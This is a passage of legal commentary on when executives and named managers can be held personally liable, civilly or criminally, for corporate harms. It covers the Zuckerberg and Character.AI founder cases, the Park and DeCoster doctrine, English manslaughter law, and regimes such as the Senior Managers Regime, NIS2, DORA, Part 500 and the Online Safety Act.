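The plaintiffs portrayed Zuckerberg as closely involved in the product. According to Courthouse News' *Zuckerberg scores win in sprawling case over addictive nature of Facebook, Instagram*, they alleged that he knew of reports linking Facebook use to worries about their bodies among girls aged 10 to 12. They also alleged that in 2020 he stopped a ban on camera filters that imitate plastic surgery, although almost two dozen experts supported the ban.

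Gonzalez Rogers dismissed these claims too, on November 7, 2024. The plaintiffs had called Zuckerberg the "guiding spirit" of the concealment, but she held that "control of corporate activity alone is insufficient" (Insurance Journal, 2024). The plaintiffs had not identified any occasion when he directed anyone to suppress information. The law firm ZwillGen describes a concern that a looser test would erase the difference between a chief executive and the company.

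The plaintiffs' main problem was that they had sued Zuckerberg for concealment, but their best evidence, his personal decision to stop the ban on filters, concerned the product's design. That decision would have helped them much more in a claim for negligent design, though they would still have needed to show that he owed them a duty and that the filters harmed them. The judge accepted that evidence might later show he took a more active part in the concealment. California was not among the 13 states, so her ruling did not test Broussard's broader rule about known hazards.

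### Character.AI's founders

An officer who personally takes part in a tort can be liable even if he is a salaried employee who owns no shares. Claimants can also try to make a company's owners pay its debts by piercing the corporate veil, which depends on how an owner used the company and doesn't require that he took part in the tort. To pierce the veil in Florida, a claimant must prove that the owner dominated the company so completely that it had no independent existence, that he used it fraudulently or for an improper purpose, and that this misuse injured the claimant.

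Both ideas appear in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a case in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking to chatbots on the Character.AI app. She sued Google, the app's maker, Character Technologies, and that company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas.

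Garcia alleged that the founders had "personally coded and designed a substantial portion" of the app's AI model and had directed employees' work on it. This allegation of participation in design was more direct than any the court had considered against Zuckerberg. But the founders did not live in Florida and argued that its courts had no jurisdiction over them.

Garcia conceded that the ordinary rules did not give the court that power. She relied instead on veil piercing, arguing that the court's power over the company extended to the founders because the company was their alter ego. According to her complaint, Google had refused to release the founders' earlier chatbot because of its safety and fairness policies, so they left and set up a company to get around those policies. In August 2024 they returned to Google as part of a $2.7 billion deal that left behind "a shell of a company".

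On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway held that these allegations could conceivably support Garcia's theory, which the founders had not rebutted with evidence. She refused to dismiss the founders for lack of jurisdiction, but gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence on the point, after which the founders could raise the objection again. The Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers represented Garcia, said the court had jurisdiction because the founders were personally involved in the product. That goes further than the order, which left the question open and did not find that either founder had helped cause the death.

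The case settled before the court could go further. A filing on January 7, 2026 showed that the agreement included both founders (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). The terms are confidential (eWEEK, *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits*), so the public does not know whether the founders paid anything themselves. Public officials have also tried to hold AI executives personally liable. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* names both founders as defendants, and Florida has claims pending against Sam Altman.

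### The executive who does not ask

The best argument for liability based on participation is that the same rule should apply to executives as to everyone else. A junior engineer who carelessly disables a safety check can be liable for the injury that follows. It would be strange to excuse the vice-president who told him to do it, especially since she had more freedom to refuse. Broussard added that, without this rule, a director could injure people through a company that could not afford to compensate them.

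However, like other tests that depend on what a leader knew, the rule gives executives a reason to stay out of decisions about safety. At a hearing in July 2024, Gonzalez Rogers said that many chief executives are hands-off but that it was "not clear to me that Mr. Zuckerberg is one of them" (Atkins (2024), in *Judge Questions Zuckerberg's Bid To Dodge Liability In MDL*). His involvement did not make him liable in the end, but the plaintiffs would have had an even weaker case against a chief executive who had never discussed the filters.

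Conway's ruling on Google raises a similar problem. Garcia accused Google of aiding and abetting Character Technologies. In Florida, that claim requires actual knowledge of the wrong, and negligent or even reckless ignorance is not enough. Conway let the claim proceed partly because Google's employees had allegedly studied the dangers of its AI models and described them in internal reports. If Google had never studied the dangers, Garcia would have had a weaker case against it.

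California's rule partly meets the objection because it covers hazards that directors reasonably should have known about. But Broussard also said that courts must judge directors by what they knew at the time. The two statements are consistent if liability requires a director to have known enough to make a careful person look further. An executive who hears that patients have had allergic reactions and asks no questions could then be liable. An executive whose staff never told her probably would not be, unless she had arranged not to hear, which courts often treat as a form of knowledge.

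## Criminal liability for failing to prevent harm

An executive whose staff never told her about a hazard will often avoid civil liability to the people it injures. But under American food and drug law, a jury can convict her of a crime even if she knew nothing about the hazard. English manslaughter law allows a far longer sentence, up to life in prison, but only if someone has died and a reasonable person who knew what she knew would have seen an obvious risk of death.

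### Dotterweich and Park

The American rule, called the responsible corporate officer doctrine, comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Buffalo Pharmacal Company bought drugs from manufacturers, put its own labels on them and shipped them to customers. Prosecutors charged the company and its president, Joseph Dotterweich, over two shipments of misbranded drugs and one of adulterated drugs. They did not claim he had known about the adulterated drugs. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, who received a $500 fine on each count and 60 days' probation.

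An appeals court overturned the conviction because it thought the law normally punished only the company. The Supreme Court restored it by five votes to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that a company can act only through people, and that some manufacturers had come to see fines on the company as a "license fee" for illegal business. Congress had therefore put the burden on anyone "standing in responsible relation to a public danger", even someone otherwise innocent. Frankfurter declined to say which employees stood in that relation and left the question to prosecutors, judges and juries.

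In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court explained what prosecutors must prove. John Park was chief executive of Acme Markets, a food chain with 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors spent 12 days at the Baltimore warehouse, where they found droppings along the walls and a hole chewed in a bale of Jello.

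The FDA wrote to Park again in January 1972. He consulted the company's head of legal affairs, who told him the Baltimore vice-president was investigating and would fix the problem. Park did not think he could do anything more useful. When the inspectors returned in March, the warehouse was cleaner, but they still found contaminated food.

Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial and testified that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates", but accepted that he was responsible for it across the company. The jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

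An appeal court ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jury to look for "wrongful action" by Park, such as gross negligence. The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three. Under Chief Justice Warren Burger's opinion, prosecutors must prove that the violation happened, that the officer's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. Burger noted that the Senate had voted in 1948 to limit the offence to wilful or grossly negligent violations, but the change was dropped in negotiations with the House.

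An officer can defend himself by claiming that he was "powerless" to prevent or correct the violation, since the law does not require the impossible. He has to produce some evidence for this, and prosecutors must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power. Park never asked the judge to put this defence to the jury. Burger doubted that it would have worked, because even if no chief executive could control daily conditions in 874 shops, he might still be able to keep rats out of 16 warehouses.

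The Philadelphia letter counted against Park even though it concerned a different building. Largely the same people handled sanitation in both cities, so the letter had put him on notice that his system of delegation was failing. A chief executive who received a bad security report from one subsidiary would similarly struggle to claim that she trusted the same team elsewhere.

Justice Potter Stewart, who dissented, thought Burger had described a negligence standard, and he agreed with that standard. He objected that the trial judge had not given it to the jury. The judge had in effect told jurors to find Park guilty if they found him responsible, which Stewart called a tautology.

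### Prison for the owners of an egg company

Dotterweich and Park paid small fines. Prison sentences under the doctrine are rare, but the Eighth Circuit upheld two in *United States v. DeCoster* (2016). Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. In 2010 the company's eggs gave salmonella to an estimated 56,000 people.

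Prosecutors acknowledged that they had found nobody at the company who knew the eggs were contaminated. But the DeCosters knew that tests of the hens and barns had come back positive for salmonella since 2006, and increasingly often. Yet the company had tested its eggs only once before July 2010, after an outbreak at a restaurant it supplied, and that test was negative. The family had already eliminated salmonella from its farms in Maine by following consultants' advice, but did not fully apply the same methods in Iowa. FDA inspectors found rodents in the barns and manure piled to the rafters of one building.

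Father and son both pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, a less serious class of crime. The judge fined them $100,000 each and sentenced them each to three months in prison. He found that they had known their employees were deceiving and bribing government inspectors, and said this was not a case of "a mere unaware corporate executive".

The DeCosters argued on appeal that the Constitution forbids imprisoning people for an offence they did not know about. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *United States v. DeCoster* describes a similar argument by business groups, which noted that the Supreme Court had approved fines under the doctrine but never prison. The appeal court upheld the sentences two to one. Judge Diana Murphy wrote that the law punished the DeCosters for their own negligence in failing to prevent the outbreak, and that three months was a relatively short sentence.

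Judge Raymond Gruender cast the second vote only because the trial judge had found negligence. He thought imprisoning an officer merely for a subordinate's violation would raise serious constitutional concerns, and so did the dissenter, Judge Arlen Beam. Two of the three judges therefore doubted that an officer who had taken reasonable care could go to prison. *DeCoster* is thus much better authority for imprisoning negligent executives than careful ones, despite the doctrine's reputation for strict liability.

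### Extending the doctrine to software

American courts normally presume that a criminal statute covers only people who knew the facts that made their conduct illegal, even if the statute does not mention knowledge. They make an exception for "public welfare offences", which usually carry light penalties and concern products that can injure many people. The Eighth Circuit applied the exception to eggs because shoppers cannot tell whether an egg is infected. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court refused to apply it to a man who said he did not know his rifle could fire automatically, partly because he faced up to ten years in prison.

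Pollution law covers officers more explicitly. The Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act define the "person" who can commit certain crimes to include "any responsible corporate officer". Congress also made some negligent pollution a crime. In *United States v. Hanousek* (1999), a federal appeals court upheld a six-month prison sentence for a railway manager in Alaska after a contractor's digger hit an oil pipeline and oil ran into a river. Edward Hanousek was at home at the time, but he was in charge of the project and had left the pipe unprotected. The court held that ordinary negligence was enough to convict him.

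Congress has not created a similar offence for insecure software. Computer crime statutes mainly cover people who break into systems. Prosecutors charged Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, and Ville Tapio, who ran a Finnish psychotherapy company, with other offences.

To extend the doctrine, a legislature would first need a rule that the company can break. The charge against Park was that Acme had kept food in a building that rodents could enter, and prosecutors did not have to show that anyone had fallen ill. A software law could similarly prohibit keeping patients' files on a server that anyone on the internet can open, or leaving a known critical flaw unrepaired for more than 30 days. Making the break-in itself the offence would be a mistake, because a skilled intruder can sometimes defeat a careful company.

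The law should then name responsible officers, as the pollution statutes do, and specify how much fault it requires. If it didn't specify the fault, a court would probably presume that the officer had to know about the open server. A workable version might make it a misdemeanour for an officer with authority over the system to fail to take reasonable care to prevent the violation. The maximum sentence would have to be short, since the *DeCoster* court relied on that when it excused prosecutors from proving knowledge.

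Suppose the hospital-records company's security chief asks for $400,000 to repair its exposed server and the chief executive refuses. The security chief can claim that he was powerless because he could not repair the server without the money, but the chief executive cannot claim this because she controlled the budget. If the security chief never asked for the money, his defence is much weaker, and the chief executive might have one if she had regularly asked him for a list of urgent repairs.

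### Gross negligence manslaughter in England

John Adomako was an anaesthetist at an eye operation when a tube came off the patient's ventilator. An alarm sounded, and he checked some of the equipment but did not notice the loose tube until the patient's heart had stopped. An expert witness said a competent anaesthetist would have recognised the problem within 15 seconds. In *R v Adomako* (1994), the House of Lords upheld his conviction for manslaughter and set the modern test. The defendant must have owed the victim a duty of care and breached it, the breach must have caused the death, and the jury must think the negligence bad enough to be criminal.

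Critics called the last part circular because it asks jurors to convict if they think the conduct was a crime. Stewart had made a similar complaint about the instructions in *Park*. The Court of Appeal rejected the criticism in *R v Misra* (2004), but made clear that the breach must create a risk of death, not just serious injury. In *R v Broughton* (2020), the court described the required negligence as "truly exceptionally bad". The risk of death must also be serious, obvious and reasonably foreseeable at the time of the breach.

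The best-known conviction of a company director under this law followed the Lyme Bay canoeing disaster. In March 1993 eight sixth-form pupils and their teacher set out by canoe from an activity centre in Lyme Regis, on the south coast of England, with two poorly qualified instructors. The group had no distress flares. Wind and waves swamped the canoes and carried them out to sea, and four of the teenagers died.

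Peter Kite, managing director of OLL Ltd, which owned the centre, was not there. But the previous year two instructors had left over safety concerns, and one had written to warn him that he might someday have to explain why somebody's child was not coming home. Kite did not make the changes the letter called for. In December 1994 a jury convicted him of manslaughter. He received three years in prison, which the Court of Appeal later reduced to two.

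Kite's case was much worse than Park's because the letter had warned him that children could die at this centre, whereas the FDA had told Park only that another warehouse had rats. Kite also ran a small company, so he was close enough to the canoeing to fix it himself.

A manager who receives no such letter has a good chance of acquittal, even if he should have known more. In *R v Rose* (2017), an optometrist failed to examine the back of a seven-year-old boy's eyes, where she would have seen signs of the fluid on his brain that later killed him. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction because the risk of death had to be obvious from what she knew at the time, not from what she would have learned from a proper examination.

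The court took a similar view of a restaurant owner in *R v Kuddus* (2019). A 15-year-old girl had mentioned her nut allergy in an online order, but nobody told the owner and chef, Mohammed Abdul Kuddus. She died after eating the meal. The court quashed his conviction because he could not have foreseen an obvious risk of death to a customer whose allergy he did not know about. Japan's unsuccessful prosecution of Tepco's former leaders also depended on what they could have foreseen.

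*Rose* is a fair limit on a crime that carries a life sentence, but unlike *Park*, it protects an executive who is ignorant of the risk. If she never asks whether the hospital software hides allergy warnings, she may not be guilty of manslaughter if a hidden warning leads to a patient's death. An American officer under a *Park*-style law would have a duty to look for the fault.

English law has a less serious offence that partly covers this gap. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, when a company commits a safety offence, a director is also guilty if it happened with his consent or connivance or through his neglect. The Court of Appeal held in *R v P Ltd* (2007) that neglect can include failing to inquire when the circumstances should have prompted him to. The offence carries a maximum of two years in prison and does not require a death. However, the Act concerns health and safety,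 so it would not normally apply to a leak of personal data.

Manslaughter law is also hard to apply to cyberattacks. In 2025 King's College Hospital in London said that an attack on its blood-testing supplier, Synnovis, had delayed a test result, and that the delay was one of several factors in a patient's death. To convict an executive for such a death, prosecutors would have to prove that she personally owed the patient a duty, that her own negligence contributed significantly to the death, and that a risk of death was obvious from what she knew.

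### Why the Corporate Manslaughter Act covers only companies

OLL was the first company in English history to be convicted of manslaughter, and its small size made this possible. A court could convict a company only if someone senior enough to count as its "directing mind" was also guilty, and at OLL that was plainly Kite. In a large company, mistakes are usually spread among many people. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sailed from Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open, 193 people died. The prosecution of its operator collapsed because the evidence did not establish that any senior manager was guilty.

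Parliament passed the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 to solve this problem. A company is now guilty if the way it managed or organised its activities caused a death through a gross breach of its duty of care, and if senior managers' role was a substantial element of the breach. Prosecutors can combine the failures of several managers, much as Barbier combined BP's mistakes, even if none of those managers is individually guilty. Convicting one manager for what they all did together would be unfair.

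Section 18 also bars prosecutors from charging anyone with helping a company to commit the offence. A joint parliamentary committee had wanted individuals to be liable in that way, but the government refused, partly because manslaughter already covered a manager whose own gross negligence killed someone. Manslaughter law can reach a manager like Kite, but it is of little use against a chief executive whose staff keep the details from her. The Act therefore made large companies easier to convict but barely changed how hard it is to convict their leaders.

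### Bills to make executives' negligence a crime

In 2019, Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic U.S. senator from Massachusetts, proposed the *Corporate Executive Accountability Act*. The bill would make it a crime for an executive officer of a company with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to "negligently permit or fail to prevent" certain violations. Like Park, the officer must have had the responsibility and authority to stop the violations.

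The bill covers any crime for which the company is convicted or makes a deal with prosecutors to avoid conviction. It also covers civil violations that affect the health, safety, finances or personal data of at least 1% of the population of the United States or of any one state, if a court finds the company liable or the company settles with a public agency. In 2019, 1% of the US population was about 3.3 million people, but 1% of Wyoming's was fewer than 6,000, so a fairly small data leak could qualify. The bill also covers violations by a company already under a court judgment or settlement for something else.

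| | US food and drug law | English gross negligence manslaughter | Warren's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must have happened | A violation by the company | A death | A listed violation by a company with over $1 billion in revenue |
| The officer's fault | Failing to use the power to prevent or correct it | Exceptionally bad negligence | Negligence |
| Must the officer have known of the danger? | No | No, but what she knew must have made a risk of death obvious | No |
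| Longest prison sentence | 1 year for a first offence without fraud | Life | 1 year, or 3 for a repeat offence |

*Senator Warren Unveils Bill to Expand Criminal Liability to Negligent Executives* (2019), from Warren's office, argues that executives escape prosecution because it is hard to prove what they knew. It is a little misleading in describing the existing food and drug law as applying when a company's negligence "causes massive harm", since Acme was guilty even though no one had fallen ill. The bill would cover many more kinds of wrongdoing than that law, but it generally requires much wider harm for civil violations.

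Companies often settle with regulators without admitting anything, but under the bill a settlement could help expose the company's executives to prosecution. Those executives would often decide whether to settle, so they might fight a case that the company ought to end. The bill would be better if it disregarded settlements and required prosecutors to prove the company's violation independently.

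The Senate referred the *Corporate Executive Accountability Act* to its Judiciary Committee and took no further action (LegiScan, 2019). Later bills have been narrower. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, October 1, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The bill would make the agents' operators and developers criminally and civilly liable.

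*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes Senator Murphy's bill on AI agent liability. A developer would be liable if it failed to install reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew or should have known that its agent could hack. "Should have known" is a negligence standard. Murphy said that executives could go to jail, but the main provisions 葉 lists name operators and developers, not officers. Adding "responsible corporate officer" would make his intention much clearer.

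Other AI bills from 2026 do not punish executives for negligent supervision. The GUARD Act on chatbots and children, which a Senate committee approved in April, would impose its criminal penalties on companies, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office. Senator Bernie Sanders' bill would ban building artificial superintelligence and allow prison sentences of up to 20 years for individuals who defy the ban, MeriTalk reports.

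### Punishment without knowledge

The Heritage Foundation's *Elizabeth Warren’s Bill Would Punish Corporate Leaders for Wrongs They Didn’t Commit* argues that criminal law should condemn acts wrong in themselves, such as robbery, and that accidental conduct deserves a civil fine at most. Justice Frank Murphy had made a more careful version of this argument in his *Dotterweich* dissent. He accepted that a company president might have to answer to his company for negligence. But he thought guilt was personal, and that a court should not attach the stigma of a crime to someone with no "consciousness of wrongdoing" unless Congress had clearly told it to.

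Frankfurter replied that somebody had to bear the hardship, and Congress could put it either on people who at least had the chance to find out what they were selling or on a public that was "wholly helpless". In *Park*, Burger added that officers take these jobs voluntarily. He admitted the law's demands on them were "perhaps onerous", but thought the public had a right to expect as much from people whose products affect its health.

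The reply is a convincing argument that officers have a duty to look. A chief executive can take an afternoon to order an inspection of Acme's warehouse or a scan of the hospital's supplier for open servers, which a shopper or patient cannot do. The reply does not justify punishing an officer who looked properly and found nothing, because she has already done what Frankfurter wanted. It therefore supports criminal liability for negligence, which is how Gruender and Stewart read *Park*, much better than it supports strict liability.

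The argument is also stronger for failures of basic security than for failures to stop advanced attacks. The methods of keeping rats out of a warehouse are old and well known, and rats do not invent new ways in. Closing an exposed server and changing a default password are also well-known precautions, but a careful company can still be breached by an intruder who uses a flaw nobody has seen before.

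Frankfurter relied on "the good sense of prosecutors" to spare officers who did not deserve punishment. That was easier to accept when the penalty was a $250 fine, as in Park's case, than when it is a year in prison. A legislature that wants sentences of that length should require negligence in the statute, as Warren's bill does, so that officers who were not negligent do not have to rely on prosecutors to stay out of prison.

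## Laws that make named managers answer for systems

In a large firm, several people usually share responsibility for a computer system. If customers' records leak, the chief executive can blame the head of technology for leaving a server open, who can in turn blame the finance chief for refusing to pay for the repair. Some lawmakers have tried to prevent this argument by settling in advance who is responsible for keeping the system safe.

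Britain passed laws to hold named bank managers responsible after the 2008 financial crisis. In 2013 a parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions.

### The UK Senior Managers Regime

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in March 2016 and now covers insurers and most other financial firms. Two regulators enforce it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how firms treat customers and behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the financial soundness of banks and insurers.

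A firm needs a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a listed senior job, such as chief executive, finance chief or, in larger firms, head of operations and technology. Its application includes a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what that person will be in charge of. Larger firms also keep a map of everyone's responsibilities, so that no important task is left without a responsible manager.

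The duty of responsibility lets the FCA punish a manager once the firm has broken a rule. Walker Morris' *The Duty of Responsibility and demonstrating reasonable steps* lists what the FCA must show: that the misconduct occurred, that the manager was responsible for that part of the business at the time, and that he did not take reasonable steps to prevent or stop it. The FCA's *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* confirms that regulators carry the burden of proof. A 2013 Act would have put the burden on the manager, presuming him guilty unless he satisfied the regulator that he had taken reasonable steps, but Parliament replaced that rule before it took effect. German company law still puts a similar burden on managers whose company sues them.

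Suppose a bank keeps customers' files on a server open to the internet, and the operations chief's statement of responsibilities covers technology. The FCA would first have to prove that the bank had broken FCA rules on systems and controls. The statement would make it hard for him to claim that the server was somebody else's job. But the FCA would still need evidence of what a careful person in his post would have done, such as ordering regular scans and checking that staff had made urgent repairs.

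The test is objective. It compares the manager's conduct with what a reasonable senior manager with the same role, responsibilities and knowledge would have done, according to Doyle Clayton's *How senior management in regulated finance can comply with dual regulation*. That is close to ordinary negligence and much easier to prove than the bad faith Delaware requires.

Despite the reference to knowledge, a manager who avoids bad news may still break the regulators' conduct rules. These rules, which Simmons & Simmons' *Conduct Rules* reproduces, require senior managers to delegate only to an appropriate person and to "oversee the discharge of the delegated responsibility effectively". An operations chief who never asks for the list of unpatched machines has probably broken that rule, regardless of what his staff kept from him.

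Regulators can fine a manager who fails these tests or ban them from working in finance. The FCA's policy, in *EG 2.11 Senior management responsibility*, is to bring cases against individuals "as well as, or instead of" firms where appropriate. Under this regime, for example, the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer over a failed computer migration.

A senior manager whose decision causes a bank to fail can be charged with a separate criminal offence, which carries up to seven years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the manager knew the decision could cause the bank to fail, and that the manager's conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected. Nobody appears to have been charged with this offence.

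### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

Firms complain mostly about the paperwork. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) concluded, ten years into the regime, that several of the statutory requirements created administrative work without improving governance or conduct. Firms had to update statements of responsibilities for changes as small as temporary cover for an absent colleague. They also had to certify every year that staff below senior manager level were fit for any job in which they could do significant harm. Large firms made thousands of these assessments, and several told the Treasury that the certificate had become a formality. Some also said that personal accountability deterred foreign candidates, particularly Americans.

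Few firms wanted to abolish the regime. Respondents to an earlier discussion paper generally agreed that it was meeting its objectives (FCA, 2025). In a PRA evaluation published in 2020, about 95% of the firms surveyed thought it had improved individuals' behaviour. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because firms have some reason to tell their regulator that its policy works. Neither exercise measured whether fewer customers lost money or data.

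The government plans to remove the certification rules and the detailed requirements for statements of responsibilities from the statute and let the regulators write their own. HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026) records that the government's bill entered the House of Lords on May 19, 2026. It had reached committee stage in the House of Commons by late November, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026).

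On October 22 the regulators proposed ending formal certification for about 139,000 people, though firms would still have to check that these staff were suitable. For some senior posts, a firm would vet the candidate itself and only notify the regulator. The FCA expects the package to save firms £229.9 million a year, about 53% of what the regime costs them, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). The FCA acknowledged that it might have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* worry that unsuitable people will get through.

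The reforms would leave the duty of responsibility in place, so they mainly loosen the checks on people before they do anything wrong. One smaller change could make the duty harder to enforce. HFW explains that since April 2026 firms have had up to six months to report changes to a statement of responsibilities, and if there are several changes in that time they need to send only the latest version. If a bank moves responsibility for technology from one manager to another in January and to a third in March, the regulator's files may never show who was in charge in February. The regulator would have to rely on the bank's records to prove it.

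### NIS2 and DORA

The EU's NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, applies to medium-sized and large organisations in fields such as energy, transport, health care and cloud computing. It classifies the more critical ones as "essential entities" and the rest as "important entities". Each member state must write the directive into its own law.

Article 20 of *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text* requires an organisation's management body, usually its board, to approve its cybersecurity measures and oversee how staff carry them out. Its members must also take training and, according to DLA Piper, know enough to identify and assess cyber risks themselves. A director will therefore struggle to argue that security was too technical to understand.

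Article 20 adds that management bodies "can be held liable for infringements". This is tougher than the European Commission's original draft, *NIS 2 Directive, Proposal 16.12.2020* (2020), which would only have made them "accountable for the non-compliance". Article 32 requires member states to make it possible to hold an essential entity's representatives liable "for breach of their duties to ensure compliance". Both articles leave it to national law to determine whom the managers must pay, how careless they must have been, and how much they might owe.

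Under Article 32, if an essential entity ignores earlier orders, the authority must set a deadline for it to fix the problem. If the entity misses the deadline, the authority can ask the relevant body or court to temporarily ban a manager at "chief executive officer or legal representative level" from managing that entity. The ban ends once the entity complies.

The ban can therefore force a stubborn company to act, but it is a poor way to punish past neglect. Suppose the chief executive of the hospital-records company ignores her security chief's memo for a year, intruders copy the patients' files, and she has the server repaired the next morning. She would not face a ban, because she complied before any deadline. She could face one if she defied the regulator, even if no files had been copied.

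Financial firms follow a separate EU regulation, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025 and does not need national laws to take effect. Article 5 makes the management body "bear the ultimate responsibility" for the firm's technology risk. The board must approve the firm's strategy for keeping its systems running, review its plans for recovering from an attack, set a suitable budget and keep its own knowledge up to date. The budget duty makes it hard for a board to hand security to a technical manager and then refuse to fund it.

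Article 50 of DORA requires member states to let regulators penalise members of the management body and other responsible individuals, but only under the conditions in national law. Because DORA sets no single European standard of fault for board members, a director could be fined in one country for neglect that would bring no penalty in another.

### Germany's answer

Germany's law implementing NIS2 took effect in December 2025, more than a year late, and covers about 29,500 organisations by the government's estimate. Section 38 of the revised *BSI-Gesetz*, the country's main cybersecurity statute, requires managers to implement and supervise the security measures the law demands. They must also attend regular training, which the security consultancy HiSolutions (2025) describes as a means of meeting those two duties. The Federal Office for Information Security gives guidance on this training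 in *Schulung für Geschäftsleitungen* (2026), where it also invites managers of companies the law doesn't cover to take part.

Section 38 settles a question that NIS2 left open. Managers who culpably breach their duties, including through negligence, are liable to their organisation under the company law that already applies to it. The new statute itself creates liability only if that company law has no suitable rule.

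Managers of a stock corporation are liable under section 93 of the Stock Corporation Act, which already covered ordinary negligence, so the new law adds less liability than they might fear. It mainly makes a breach easier to identify, because the supervisory board can point to a manager's specific duty to supervise security. A manager can still dispute whether the law required a particular repair in a particular month, since organisations only have to take appropriate and proportionate measures.

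German supervisors can also suspend managers of the most critical organisations that defy official orders. No suspension appears to have been made public in Germany or elsewhere in the EU. That is weak evidence of how strict the authorities will be, because many countries were slow to adopt the directive. In May 2025, seven months after the deadline, the European Commission formally warned 19 countries that they had not fully adopted it.

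### Two signatures in New York

New York regulates the cybersecurity of financial businesses through 23 NYCRR 500, usually called Part 500. It covers businesses that the state's Department of Financial Services licenses, including banks, insurers, mortgage companies and virtual currency firms.

By April 15 each year, a covered business must either certify that it materially complied with the rule during the previous year or acknowledge that it did not. An acknowledgment must identify the failures and either give a timetable for fixing them or confirm that they have been fixed. Under the department's 2023 amendments, the highest-ranking executive and the security chief must both sign. BakerHostetler's *Are you ready for it* quotes the department as wanting both to have "active involvement with cybersecurity compliance". The filing due in April 2026 was the first to cover all the amendments,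 according to Cooley's *NYDFS Refresher Series*.

Signing the certificate makes it harder for a chief executive to claim that nobody told her about security, because she has vouched for it in writing. But Part 500 has no separate penalty for the people who sign. A signatory who knows the certificate is false could commit an offence under New York's general law on false filings, while one who signs carelessly faces much less legal risk. The department's best-known penalties for improper certificates were against companies, such as the cruise operator Carnival, which agreed to pay $5 million in 2022.

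The requirement also achieves little in a very small business. Big I New York's *The Cybersecurity Certification of Compliance Has Changed*, written for independent insurance agents, says that most of the group's members have no security chief. If the same person runs the agency and its cybersecurity, that person signs twice. But 92% of the members qualify for a partial exemption from the rule, so they also have less to comply with.

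### Named managers under the Online Safety Act

The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* can make managers criminally liable, but on narrower grounds than is often assumed. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can send an online service an information notice demanding data about how the service operates, and can require the company to name a senior manager who could reasonably be expected to ensure compliance. The company must tell that manager about the notice and the consequences of ignoring it.

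If the company then commits an offence by failing to comply, the named manager is guilty too if he failed to take "all reasonable steps" to prevent it. He can be guilty even if he did not want the company to disobey. He has a defence if he did not know that the company had named him, or if he was not a senior manager. Fountain Court Chambers (2023) called this form of individual liability "highly unusual" while Parliament was still debating the bill.

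The offence protects Ofcom's access to information and does not punish a manager simply because his platform hurt a child. RPC's *Criminal Liability for Senior Managers under the Online Safety Act* describes another route that comes closer to doing so. An officer is also guilty if the company commits an offence with his consent or connivance, or through his neglect. One such offence, which carries up to two years in prison, is failing without a reasonable excuse to take certain steps to protect children after Ofcom has found a breach and ordered the company to take them. As with a ban under NIS2, the company must normally defy the regulator before its managers face a penalty.

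Ofcom's early penalties were against companies. It fined one provider £20,000 for failing to answer information requests, plus £100 for each day of further delay (DLA Piper, 2025). It fined First Time Videos £80,000 for inadequate age checks on pornography (Reed Smith, *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, 2026). No prosecution of a named manager appears to have become public.

### Who can make the manager pay

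Commentators often say that laws like these create personal liability. The law firm Pinsent Masons and *NIS 2 Management Liability*, from the security vendor Bastion, both warn that managers could be "held personally liable" under NIS2. That is true, but it does not mean that a patient whose records leaked can sue the chief executive.

| Law | Who is covered | Fault required | What the individual risks | Known use against an individual |
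|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers Regime | Senior managers of UK financial firms | Failing to take reasonable steps | Fine or ban | Yes |
| NIS2 | Management bodies of essential and important entities | Left to national law; a ban requires a missed deadline | Liability under national law; temporary ban at essential entities | None |
| DORA | Management bodies of EU financial firms | Left to national law | Penalties under national law | None |
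| Germany's section 38 | Managers of organisations under NIS2 | Negligence | Damages to the organisation | None |
| New York's Part 500 | Top executive and security chief of licensed financial businesses | No separate standard for signatories | No separate penalty in the rule | None |
| Online Safety Act | Named managers and other officers of online services | Failing to take all reasonable steps, or neglect | Criminal conviction | None |

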